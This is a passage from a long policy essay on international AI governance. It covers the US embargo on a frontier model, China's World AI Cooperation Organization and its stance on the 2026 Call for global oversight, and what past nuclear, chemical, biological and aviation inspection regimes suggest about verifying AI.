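The legal basis was doubtful too. The government relied on a 2018 export control law and on rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server never receives the software, according to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

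Trump's promise not to require licences and Lutnick's demand for one came only ten days apart. The two are easier to reconcile if the administration objects mainly to foreign control of AI than if it objects to government control as such. Lutnick was using American law to decide who abroad could use an American product, and he asked no international body for permission.

Other decisions fit this reading. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the government used its models. On 5 June Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly impose such limits. The administration is evidently willing to put heavy pressure on a developer when it thinks national security is at stake.

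A senior Pentagon official had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a liar, and Rasser thinks a fair observer could conclude that personal animosity played a part in the order. One hurried order against a company already in conflict with the government is weak evidence of a settled policy. It still shows that officials were willing to stop a frontier model and found a legal tool that worked for 18 days.

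The embargo hurt businesses in the countries that Helberg was courting. A business in Berlin or Panama City that had built its services on Fable 5 lost them overnight because of a letter it had never seen. Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, argued in an essay on 1 July that the embargo had damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. The embargo also gave other governments a new reason to want the digital sovereignty that Helberg advised against.

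### Disagreement inside the United States

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security risks of frontier models. It would have emergency legal powers, a proper budget and protection against industry influence, and it could eventually recognise allied countries' reviews. He expects critics to say that companies or politicians would capture such an agency. He replies that near-total capture already occurred in June, when one company's unverified claim about another decided what the public could use.

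His proposal is more compatible with the administration's stated principles than it may look. The agency would be American and answer to American courts. Mutual recognition would require allies to trust one another's work, as aviation regulators often do, but it would not put an organisation above them.

Congress has not passed the national safety law that OpenAI wants, although Sam Liccardo, a House Democrat from California, wrote to the Commerce Department about the export controls six days after Lutnick's letter. Some states have acted sooner than Congress, so companies face several sets of American rules, and the White House's case for relying on national law depends partly on states that it does not control.

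Some American lawyers reject the administration's position. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from technology executives make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Harold Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Barack Obama, so he knows how reluctant the department is to accept binding international commitments.

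The companies that Landau praised are divided. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers made commitments towards a slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that AI could move "so fast that people can no longer follow" what was happening. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, notes that the 2026 Call, which the United States did not join, echoed Anthropic's proposal for a global body. Kratsios was therefore defending OpenAI and Anthropic against a kind of oversight that both companies had requested.

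Others in the industry have been closer to the administration's position. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Blinken's meeting in December 2024 that there was no evidence that current AI posed any existential risk. He still wanted governments to align their rules with each other, but he wanted those rules kept light so that developers could keep releasing open-weight models without obstruction.

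The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a safety standards body does not fit neatly into any of these camps. Its lack of government oversight should please an administration that trusts private companies more than officials. But the three companies would accept common limits on how they build AI, and their standards could spread abroad with their products. An administration that wants American AI to be what Kratsios called the "global gold standard" would then have to decide whether companies alone should define that standard.

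## What China supports and what it refuses

The Chinese government also stayed out of the 2026 Call, but it does not share the US government's objection to global governance. Its diplomats have spent years asking for an international AI framework under the UN, and in July 2026 China founded an AI organisation that any state may join. The Chinese government has been much more reluctant to accept outside checks on what its own developers build.

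### Principles China has backed

China endorsed the Bletchley declaration, the Paris statement and the closing declaration of the New Delhi summit. It has also made its own proposals, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping launched in 2023. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, highlights two of the initiative's principles: respect for each country's sovereignty over how it uses AI, and the development of AI as a public good under the UN.

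In July 2024 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 140 co-sponsors, compared with about 120 for the American resolution that March. The Assembly adopted both unanimously, and neither is binding.

The Global Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in September 2025, has a similar name but covers international institutions in general. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented it as an answer to governance failures in peace, development and security. Chinese officials treat AI as an early trial of the initiative. People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) quotes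 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, calling AI a "litmus test" for global governance.

The ministry's wording on AI has hardly changed. Guo said in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) that the UN should be the "main channel" and that all countries should build a framework on "broad-based consensus".

This formula suits China. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and the 2024 resolution showed how many of them China can win over. China can also veto any binding order from the Security Council. A consensus requirement would protect it further, because a large country can withhold agreement until the others weaken the text. China's preference can still be sincere, since governments usually favour the forum where they have the most support. The United States does the same when it builds coalitions around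 its own technology.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most concrete step is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The agreement stayed open for signature until 31 July, as Georgia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Georgian Ambassador Signs Agreement* notes. SESEC lists 37 countries that had signed or joined:

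- **Asia, including Russia:** Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam
- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela
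- **Europe:** Belarus, Georgia and Serbia

By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate, based on 37 members, that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure looks high, since the members do not include India, the United States or any EU country.

Some WAICO members also back the Western-led texts. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the 2026 Call two months after signing the WAICO agreement, and Kazakhstan also belongs to the American partnership Pax Silica. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres attended the WAICO signing and later welcomed the Call.

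### What the charter allows

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, gives the fullest account of the agreement (2026). WAICO's purposes include wider access to AI, a non-discriminatory environment for developing it, and a joint response to its risks. Like the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, it covers only civilian AI.

The agreement creates a Council, in which all members sit, and a Secretariat to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could carry a decision. China has no veto, so the other members could outvote it. But as a founder that hosts the headquarters and probably supplies much of the expertise, China also has influence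 that doesn't depend on votes.

WAICO can start work after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that with three members, two would make a quorum, and a single vote in favour could settle a decision if the other member present abstained. China ratified first. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported on 9 November that the standing committee of the national legislature had approved the agreement, and that the foreign ministry had promised to get the organisation running. Two more countries must ratify before WAICO can start work.

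WAICO's income will come from annual contributions, on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, and from fees for its services. Its Council may also accept money from companies and individuals, provided that the gifts don't distort the organisation's aims. That condition would matter a great deal if WAICO ever wrote rules for the companies that fund it.

It is uncertain whether WAICO could write such rules. One of its functions is to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and Magliveras thinks it could eventually produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. But the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported at the launch that WAICO was a platform for exchange and would put no unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, but a government planning binding safety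 rules would be unlikely to present the organisation this way.

Magliveras describes no power for WAICO to inspect a laboratory, test a model, demand an incident report or punish a member. The main duty he mentions for members is paying the annual contribution, and a member can leave with a year's notice. WAICO is therefore further from being a regulator than the institution in the 2026 Call, which would at least enable verification.

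The organisation's priorities also seem to have moved away from rules. In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, CCTV listed the organisation's initial areas of work. The first was building capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and technical cooperation, followed by matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and then supporting the UN. The list did not include guidelines, although members would still share good practice and look for agreement on policy.

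Many members probably prefer it that way. Mills quotes the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that researchers and developers in all 54 African countries have a combined total of fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. A ban on very large training runs would hardly affect a government in that position, which has much to gain from a supplier.

China is the only WAICO member with developers near the frontier, so a WAICO rule on frontier models would for now restrict almost only Chinese companies. The Chinese government could propose such a rule to show that it would accept common safeguards, without waiting for the United States, but it has not done so.

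### Why China did not sign the 2026 Call

The Chinese government appears to have given no official reason for staying out of the Call. On 22 September, the day after the launch, the foreign ministry urged everyone to promote open, inclusive AI that benefits all, according to a headline in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026), but that appeal is too general to explain China's absence. Other governments kept joining, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries by 25 September, still without China. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what China has said and signed elsewhere.

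China is unlikely to have objected to the principle of human control. In October Wang Yi told two American visitors that AI must remain under human control and that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". That is close to what the leaders behind the Call wanted. The Call's origin outside the UN doesn't explain much either, because China signed the Paris statement, which also came from outside the UN. The Call also asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms, which matches China's own formula.

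The demand for outside evaluation is a more convincing explanation. China has signed general texts, but it stayed out of the Seoul agreement on risk thresholds and both 2026 texts, all of which involve measuring what developers' models can do. There are only a few cases, though, and China may have had different reasons each time.

Commercial strategy may have strengthened China's reluctance. Chinese companies are trying to get their cheaper, open models adopted around the world, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and WAICO's functions include building an open-source ecosystem. Strict testing would put more pressure on companies that publish their models than on those that sell access, because a published model cannot be withdrawn, whereas a company that sells access can add safeguards later.

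Timing may also have played a part. China had launched its own organisation only two months earlier and was still recruiting members, so it had little reason to help create another. Signing would also have meant accepting a political commitment that the United States, its main rival, was not going to make.

### What the charge of "fearmongering" was about

A week before the Call, the Chinese foreign ministry attacked "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", which it said would only disrupt global AI governance. The statement came just after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking for slower AI development, so many readers could take it as a rejection of the warnings about AI. The Associated Press, in the ABC News article, presented it as criticism of the essay.

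The ministry was more specific in the heading of its 14 September post, reproduced in Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026), where it labelled the post a response to claims that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger US national security. The two accounts are compatible, since Amodei also asked the United States in his essay to keep its restrictions on chip sales to China. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, focused on that request and called his remarks a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

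So the ministry was objecting to the idea that China is the danger. Its response was much milder the next day, when a reporter asked directly about American calls to slow down. Guo said that because AI was developing so fast, it was all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He did not call the warnings exaggerated or say that China would slow down.

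The question came up again on 8 December. *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a journalist asked for China's view of Amodei's position that the industry should not pause without a global agreement that included China. Mao Ning, another ministry spokesperson, answered that governments should judge carefully how much to regulate and should quickly improve their measures against loss of control. According to National Business Daily, she also said that China supported detailed discussion and practical cooperation on AI safety at the UN.

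ABC Nyheter's Norwegian headline *Kina støtter internasjonal KI-regulering* (2026) means "China supports international AI regulation." That is fair but incomplete, because Mao spoke of a "framework" and did not mention binding rules or a slower pace. Within three months, the ministry had faced the question twice without answering yes or no. This vagueness lets China present itself as responsible while it waits to see what the United States would offer.

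### Monopolies, blocs and chips

China's firmest objections concern who controls AI. At the Security Council meeting in September it warned against exclusive technology blocs. Earlier that month Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, told workshop participants from 37 countries that AI might make "the rich richer and the strong stronger". In Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure Al delivers sustainable value* (2026), he linked the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies to future conflict.

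Chinese officials apply the same argument to American policy. US-led restrictions keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, and Chinese officials describe such controls as an attempt to preserve technological dominance, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, an analysis on policycn.com. On 9 December, Mao Ning responded to reports that the CIA was helping American AI companies keep their lead. She criticised the pursuit of "absolute advantage and technological monopoly" and promised to defend China's right to development, according to Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026).

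The complaint has some basis. American officials openly say they want to stay ahead, and the State Department reportedly prepared a letter telling countries to choose between its coalition and China's. Guterres used similar language in Shanghai, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

But the phrase "right to development" covers two different situations. A university in Zambia may lack the chips to train even a small model, while a Chinese laboratory that competes with OpenAI lacks the best chips. Helping the university creates little danger, but supplying the laboratory could speed up the race that worries the leaders behind the Call. By speaking for developing countries as a group, China gains sympathy for its laboratories from governments that care mainly about cases like the university's.

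The argument about monopoly also makes verification harder. The United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, while Mao accused US intelligence agencies of stealing other countries' trade secrets. A government that believes its rival steals secrets will expect foreign inspectors to be spies. China could sincerely support common standards and still keep inspectors out of its laboratories.

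### Safety rules inside China

A government that already regulates its AI developers would give up less by accepting common safeguards, and China regulates them more than the United States does at federal level. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of this concerns political content, and outsiders can learn little from it about whether a model can break into a computer network. Still, Chinese companies are used to satisfying the state before they launch a product, so compulsory testing would not be new to them.

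On 14 September, the day of the "fearmongering" post, the authorities also released the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It updates an official classification of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative ways to deal with them. Developers can depart from these recommendations more easily than from a law.

Guo mentioned the framework the next day, when a reporter asked how China assesses the risks of AI. The framework shows that Chinese officials are working on AI risk at home as well as talking about it abroad. But the ministry can also use it in diplomacy as proof that China acts responsibly, and it does not show how strictly officials would treat a leading Chinese developer.

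China may adopt binding rules later. In the same answer, Guo said that China was working to improve its laws, regulations and ethical rules to prevent abuse and misuse of AI. In Xinhua's report of his remarks, he named no new law or date, so it is unclear whether developers will have to guard against loss of control while training and testing a model.

### Concern or a bid for influence

One of the two main explanations for China's position is that its leaders have come to fear, as many Western scientists do, that AI could escape control, and that they want rules everyone helps to write. The updated safety framework and the ministry's calls for safeguards against loss of control fit this explanation.

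On another reading, China is gaining influence while giving up little. WAICO places no known restriction on Chinese developers, and it offers training and technology to countries that may then build their services on Chinese models. Those countries would have a practical reason to prefer technical standards that suit those models, and could defend those standards in UN bodies. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether members will shape WAICO's standards or adopt Chinese ones.

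Both readings can be true, since a government may fear a technology and also want to write the rules for it, as the US government did under President Biden. It would be more useful to know how much China would give up for safety, but most of its actions so far don't show this. We would expect workshops, declarations and new WAICO members on either reading, because they bring China goodwill and require it to give up little.

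Accepting foreign inspection would be the strongest evidence that China is worried about AI. China would have to let outsiders test a leading Chinese model, with enough access to find what the developer had missed, and accept the risk that they would learn something valuable. A refusal would be much weaker evidence that China is not worried. The United States also refuses international oversight, and a government that is very afraid of AI could still refuse inspection because it is more worried about spies.

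Some smaller steps would also be informative:

- **Holding back a model.** If Chinese regulators stopped a leading company from publishing an open-weight model because it had failed a test for dangerous abilities, they would be giving up sales and prestige for safety.
- **Reporting an accident.** China could tell all affected countries promptly when a Chinese AI agent entered a foreign system, even if the news embarrassed a national champion.
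- **Proposing a specific rule.** At the UN's Global Dialogue in May 2027, China could offer a draft with a capability threshold and a method of checking it, in place of another appeal for consensus.
- **Giving WAICO real duties.** The Council could require members to test frontier models and share the results, with evaluators from several countries.

A strict domestic law would be more ambiguous. Enforcing it against China's best laboratories would be good evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but other countries would still have to trust those officials' account of what the tests had found.

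## What bodies for other dangerous technologies show

Since 1946, governments have debated whether to let foreigners inspect their most sensitive work on atomic energy, chemical weapons, biological weapons and aircraft, and they have settled on a different arrangement each time. Supporters of an AI body most often cite the nuclear case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, but most of these also stress its limits.

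For each case, it helps to ask what the body controlled, who could inspect, what the great powers gained, how long it took and what failed.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. A group of American advisers, who mostly followed the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly on the dangerous parts of atomic energy. They left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman, to negotiate at the UN. Baruch kept most of the proposal but added punishments.

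Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the 14 June speech in which Bernard Baruch proposed an international atomic authority. The authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, including the plants that make material for bombs. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and control the world's uranium and thorium. Baruch also wanted it to lead the world in atomic research, because otherwise its staff might not recognise misuse.

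International ownership was partly a way to make inspection easier. An inspector at a nationally owned plant has to work out whether the owners are secretly diverting material. If no country may run such a plant, an inspector only has to find one, because its existence is "an unambiguous danger signal". An AI version would give one international laboratory the sole right to train frontier models, so any other very large training run would be a breach. Hatz's review includes a 2024 proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revives the idea of international control for AI.

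The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the control system was working. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with countries first banning nuclear weapons and then discussing how to check the ban. He also refused to give up the veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

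Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, argue that the Baruch Plan had so many problems that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. One problem was that the plan began with a survey of uranium, so the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its research and its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both at once.

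Soviet secrecy was a harder problem. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed more than Joseph Stalin was willing to show. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". American officials now object to AI governance in similar terms.

It is also doubtful that Stalin wanted any agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from his archive in which he approved a proposal for permanent international control with inspection bodies. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. A government can propose inspection without intending to accept it, and this is a reason to be cautious about any government's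 general statements on AI.

Many American officials were half-hearted too, because they thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed the Soviets lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, three years after Baruch's speech.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is only one case, and that a single shock could have changed the outcome. They also think Baruch's fight over the veto was largely pointless, because if a country had broken the treaty, the others could have acted against it with or without a vote. This suggests that an AI body's formal power to punish matters less than its members' willingness to act.

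### The nuclear bargain that followed

The IAEA began as a proposal by President Dwight Eisenhower in December 1953 for an agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. It opened in 1957 to help countries with nuclear technology and check that they did not use that help to make weapons, but it would not own national plants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the agency's first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

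The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, gave the agency most of its present work. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they could expect access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) only had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

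The great powers benefited greatly from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They kept their arsenals, sold reactors and made it less likely that other countries would build bombs. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

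The five nuclear-weapon states still do not have to open their weapons programmes to inspection. In 2024, the IAEA applied nuclear safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. In those five states, it checked only selected facilities that their governments had offered.

The biggest problem with copying the IAEA is that its inspectors look hardest at countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the most capable AI models come from the United States and China. An agency that exempted those two countries in the same way would miss most of what worries the governments behind the 2026 Call. It would be useful mainly for stopping dangerous AI from spreading to other countries.

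Thirteen of the 35 seats on the IAEA's governing board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the board can report a state to the UN Security Council if it thinks the state is breaking its agreement, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself. Guaranteed seats could make an AI body more acceptable to the United States and China, but they would also give the countries with the most to hide a say in every investigation.

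The agency is fairly small. It employs about 2,500 people and has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. Somewhat more than a third of that budget pays for nuclear safeguards, which therefore cost not much more than €100,000 per inspected site. So money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to inspecting a few dozen AI data centres.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Nuclear accounting works like stocktaking in a shop. The operator of a plant records its opening stock, adds what arrives and subtracts what leaves to calculate what the plant should contain. The operator then measures what is actually there, and inspectors check the records and some of the measurements.

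Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If the year-end measurement is 109 kg, inspectors have to decide whether the discrepancy comes from measurement error, material stuck in the pipes or theft.

They compare the gap with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make one bomb, allowing for losses in production. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further processing before it can be used in a bomb, the threshold is 75 kg of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as the IAEA (2026) noted in a report on Iran.

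Accounting works less well at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. So inspectors also use cameras, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

IAEA inspectors don't watch every country equally. The agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that staff work out the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon and how long each would take. Routes of two years or less count as near-term. Short routes that involve sensitive material get the most frequent checks. An AI inspectorate could similarly concentrate on the few developers nearest to a capability threshold, but it has no equivalent of the 8 kg, because nobody can say how much compute, or what test score, is enough for one catastrophe.

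### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was all accounted for. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

In response, the agency adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must report much more, including its nuclear research and the manufacture of important equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. The new rules came six years after the discovery, and states may still refuse them. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with nuclear safeguards agreements had a protocol in force.

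The difference shows in the agency's findings. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024, it could conclude for only 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. Even the United States does not always insist on the protocol. Its planned nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia omits the protocol, though the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the inspection terms "very satisfactory", according to nuclear-news' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal ‘very satisfactory’* (2026).

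Inspections in North Korea gave other governments years of warning, but those governments could not agree on a response that stopped its nuclear weapons programme. In 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The inspectors asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. It expelled inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned for a time but have been out since 2009. In *Safeguards in 2025*, the IAEA promises to be ready to return "if and when requested".

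Iran shows how inspection can break down in a war. It has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The UN nuclear agency last recorded 440.9 kg of Iranian uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). This stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by December 2026 they had not verified it for well over a year.

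Inspectors also do not know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day (Reuters (2026), *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). In November 2026 the United States and three European countries accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the US president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities, and it worries about who will see what inspectors learn.

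That excuse is convenient for a government with something to hide, but the fear behind it is reasonable, because an enemy could use a list of nuclear sites to choose targets. A state that had to declare its biggest AI data centres might have the same worry, particularly if a rival had talked about destroying them.

None of this means that nuclear safeguards have failed. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances, costs and public opinion also helped limit the spread, so it is hard to say how much the inspectors contributed.

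### Chemical weapons and private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies the same rules to the great powers as to every other member. It bans chemical weapons, and its inspectors watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of them. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. The United States and Russia had owned most of the total. Both had nuclear weapons and no longer had much need for chemical ones, which probably made inspection easier to accept.

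The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to dealing with private companies. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can also be made into mustard gas. Companies that handle such chemicals above set amounts must declare them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then inspects a selection of plants, and it made about 240 visits a year before the pandemic. Inspectors look for banned production, and companies can protect secrets unrelated to that.

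American chemical companies helped test the inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. They had good intentions, but they also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, because members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The AI certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed would use the same kind of trade pressure.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, about 17 years after detailed negotiations began. The US Congress then let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis, which set an unhelpful example. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member state, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

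The worst failure was in Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. As with North Korea, inspectors could establish what had happened, but the Security Council was too divided to punish the government.

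### Biological weapons and a promise without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The lack of inspectors made agreement quick. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, and the great powers gave up little by signing.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale mainly from defectors, starting in 1989, because the treaty gave them no right to inspect Soviet facilities.

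From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials said the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put the secrets of defence laboratories and of drug and biotechnology companies at risk. The convention has since had only a few support staff. Members resumed discussions on verification after 2022.

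The technical part of the American objection had some merit. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a few cells can multiply into a large stock within days, so a "significant quantity" means very little. But drug and chemical companies had both worried about trade secrets, and the chemical industry found inspections it could accept. The companies' attitudes mattered a great deal. Amodei and Altman have proposed on-site inspectors for their own AI companies, so the US government cannot simply cite the industry's secrets as its reason to refuse, though other developers may be less willing.

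### Aviation and the inspection of inspectors

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) deals with accidents more than weapons. Governments drew up its founding convention in Chicago in 1944, which took effect in 1947. Every country clearly benefited, because an airline needs other countries to let its aircraft in. The United States, with the largest aircraft industry, also gained a world market with common rules.

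ICAO sets standards for areas including pilot licences, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation. A state that cannot meet a standard may depart from it by notifying ICAO, but other states can then refuse to recognise its certificates. ICAO's auditors examine national regulators rather than airlines, checking whether a country has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and the power to ground an unsafe operator. Compulsory audits began in 1999, more than fifty years after ICAO was founded.

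In 2015 auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) raised serious concerns about how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and checked its airlines again, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. ICAO had fined nobody, but other governments had acted on its findings under their own laws.

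An audit of this kind can miss a failure inside a respected regulator. ICAO had rated American oversight highly, but the US aviation agency had delegated much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. After the second, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. An AI body that only audited governments would face the same risk if a government relied too heavily on its leading developer's tests. China's earlier grounding also suggests why countries should keep the right to act on their own judgement.

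### Where AI differs

Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can make another at almost no cost, which is not true of uranium or aircraft. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a related criticism of an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of material, but AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. A new agency would therefore copy the IAEA's structure but lack the evidence that makes its findings credible.

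Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told the Russian news site Lenta in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban was practically impossible, because the leading work may be secret and the technology has so many users.

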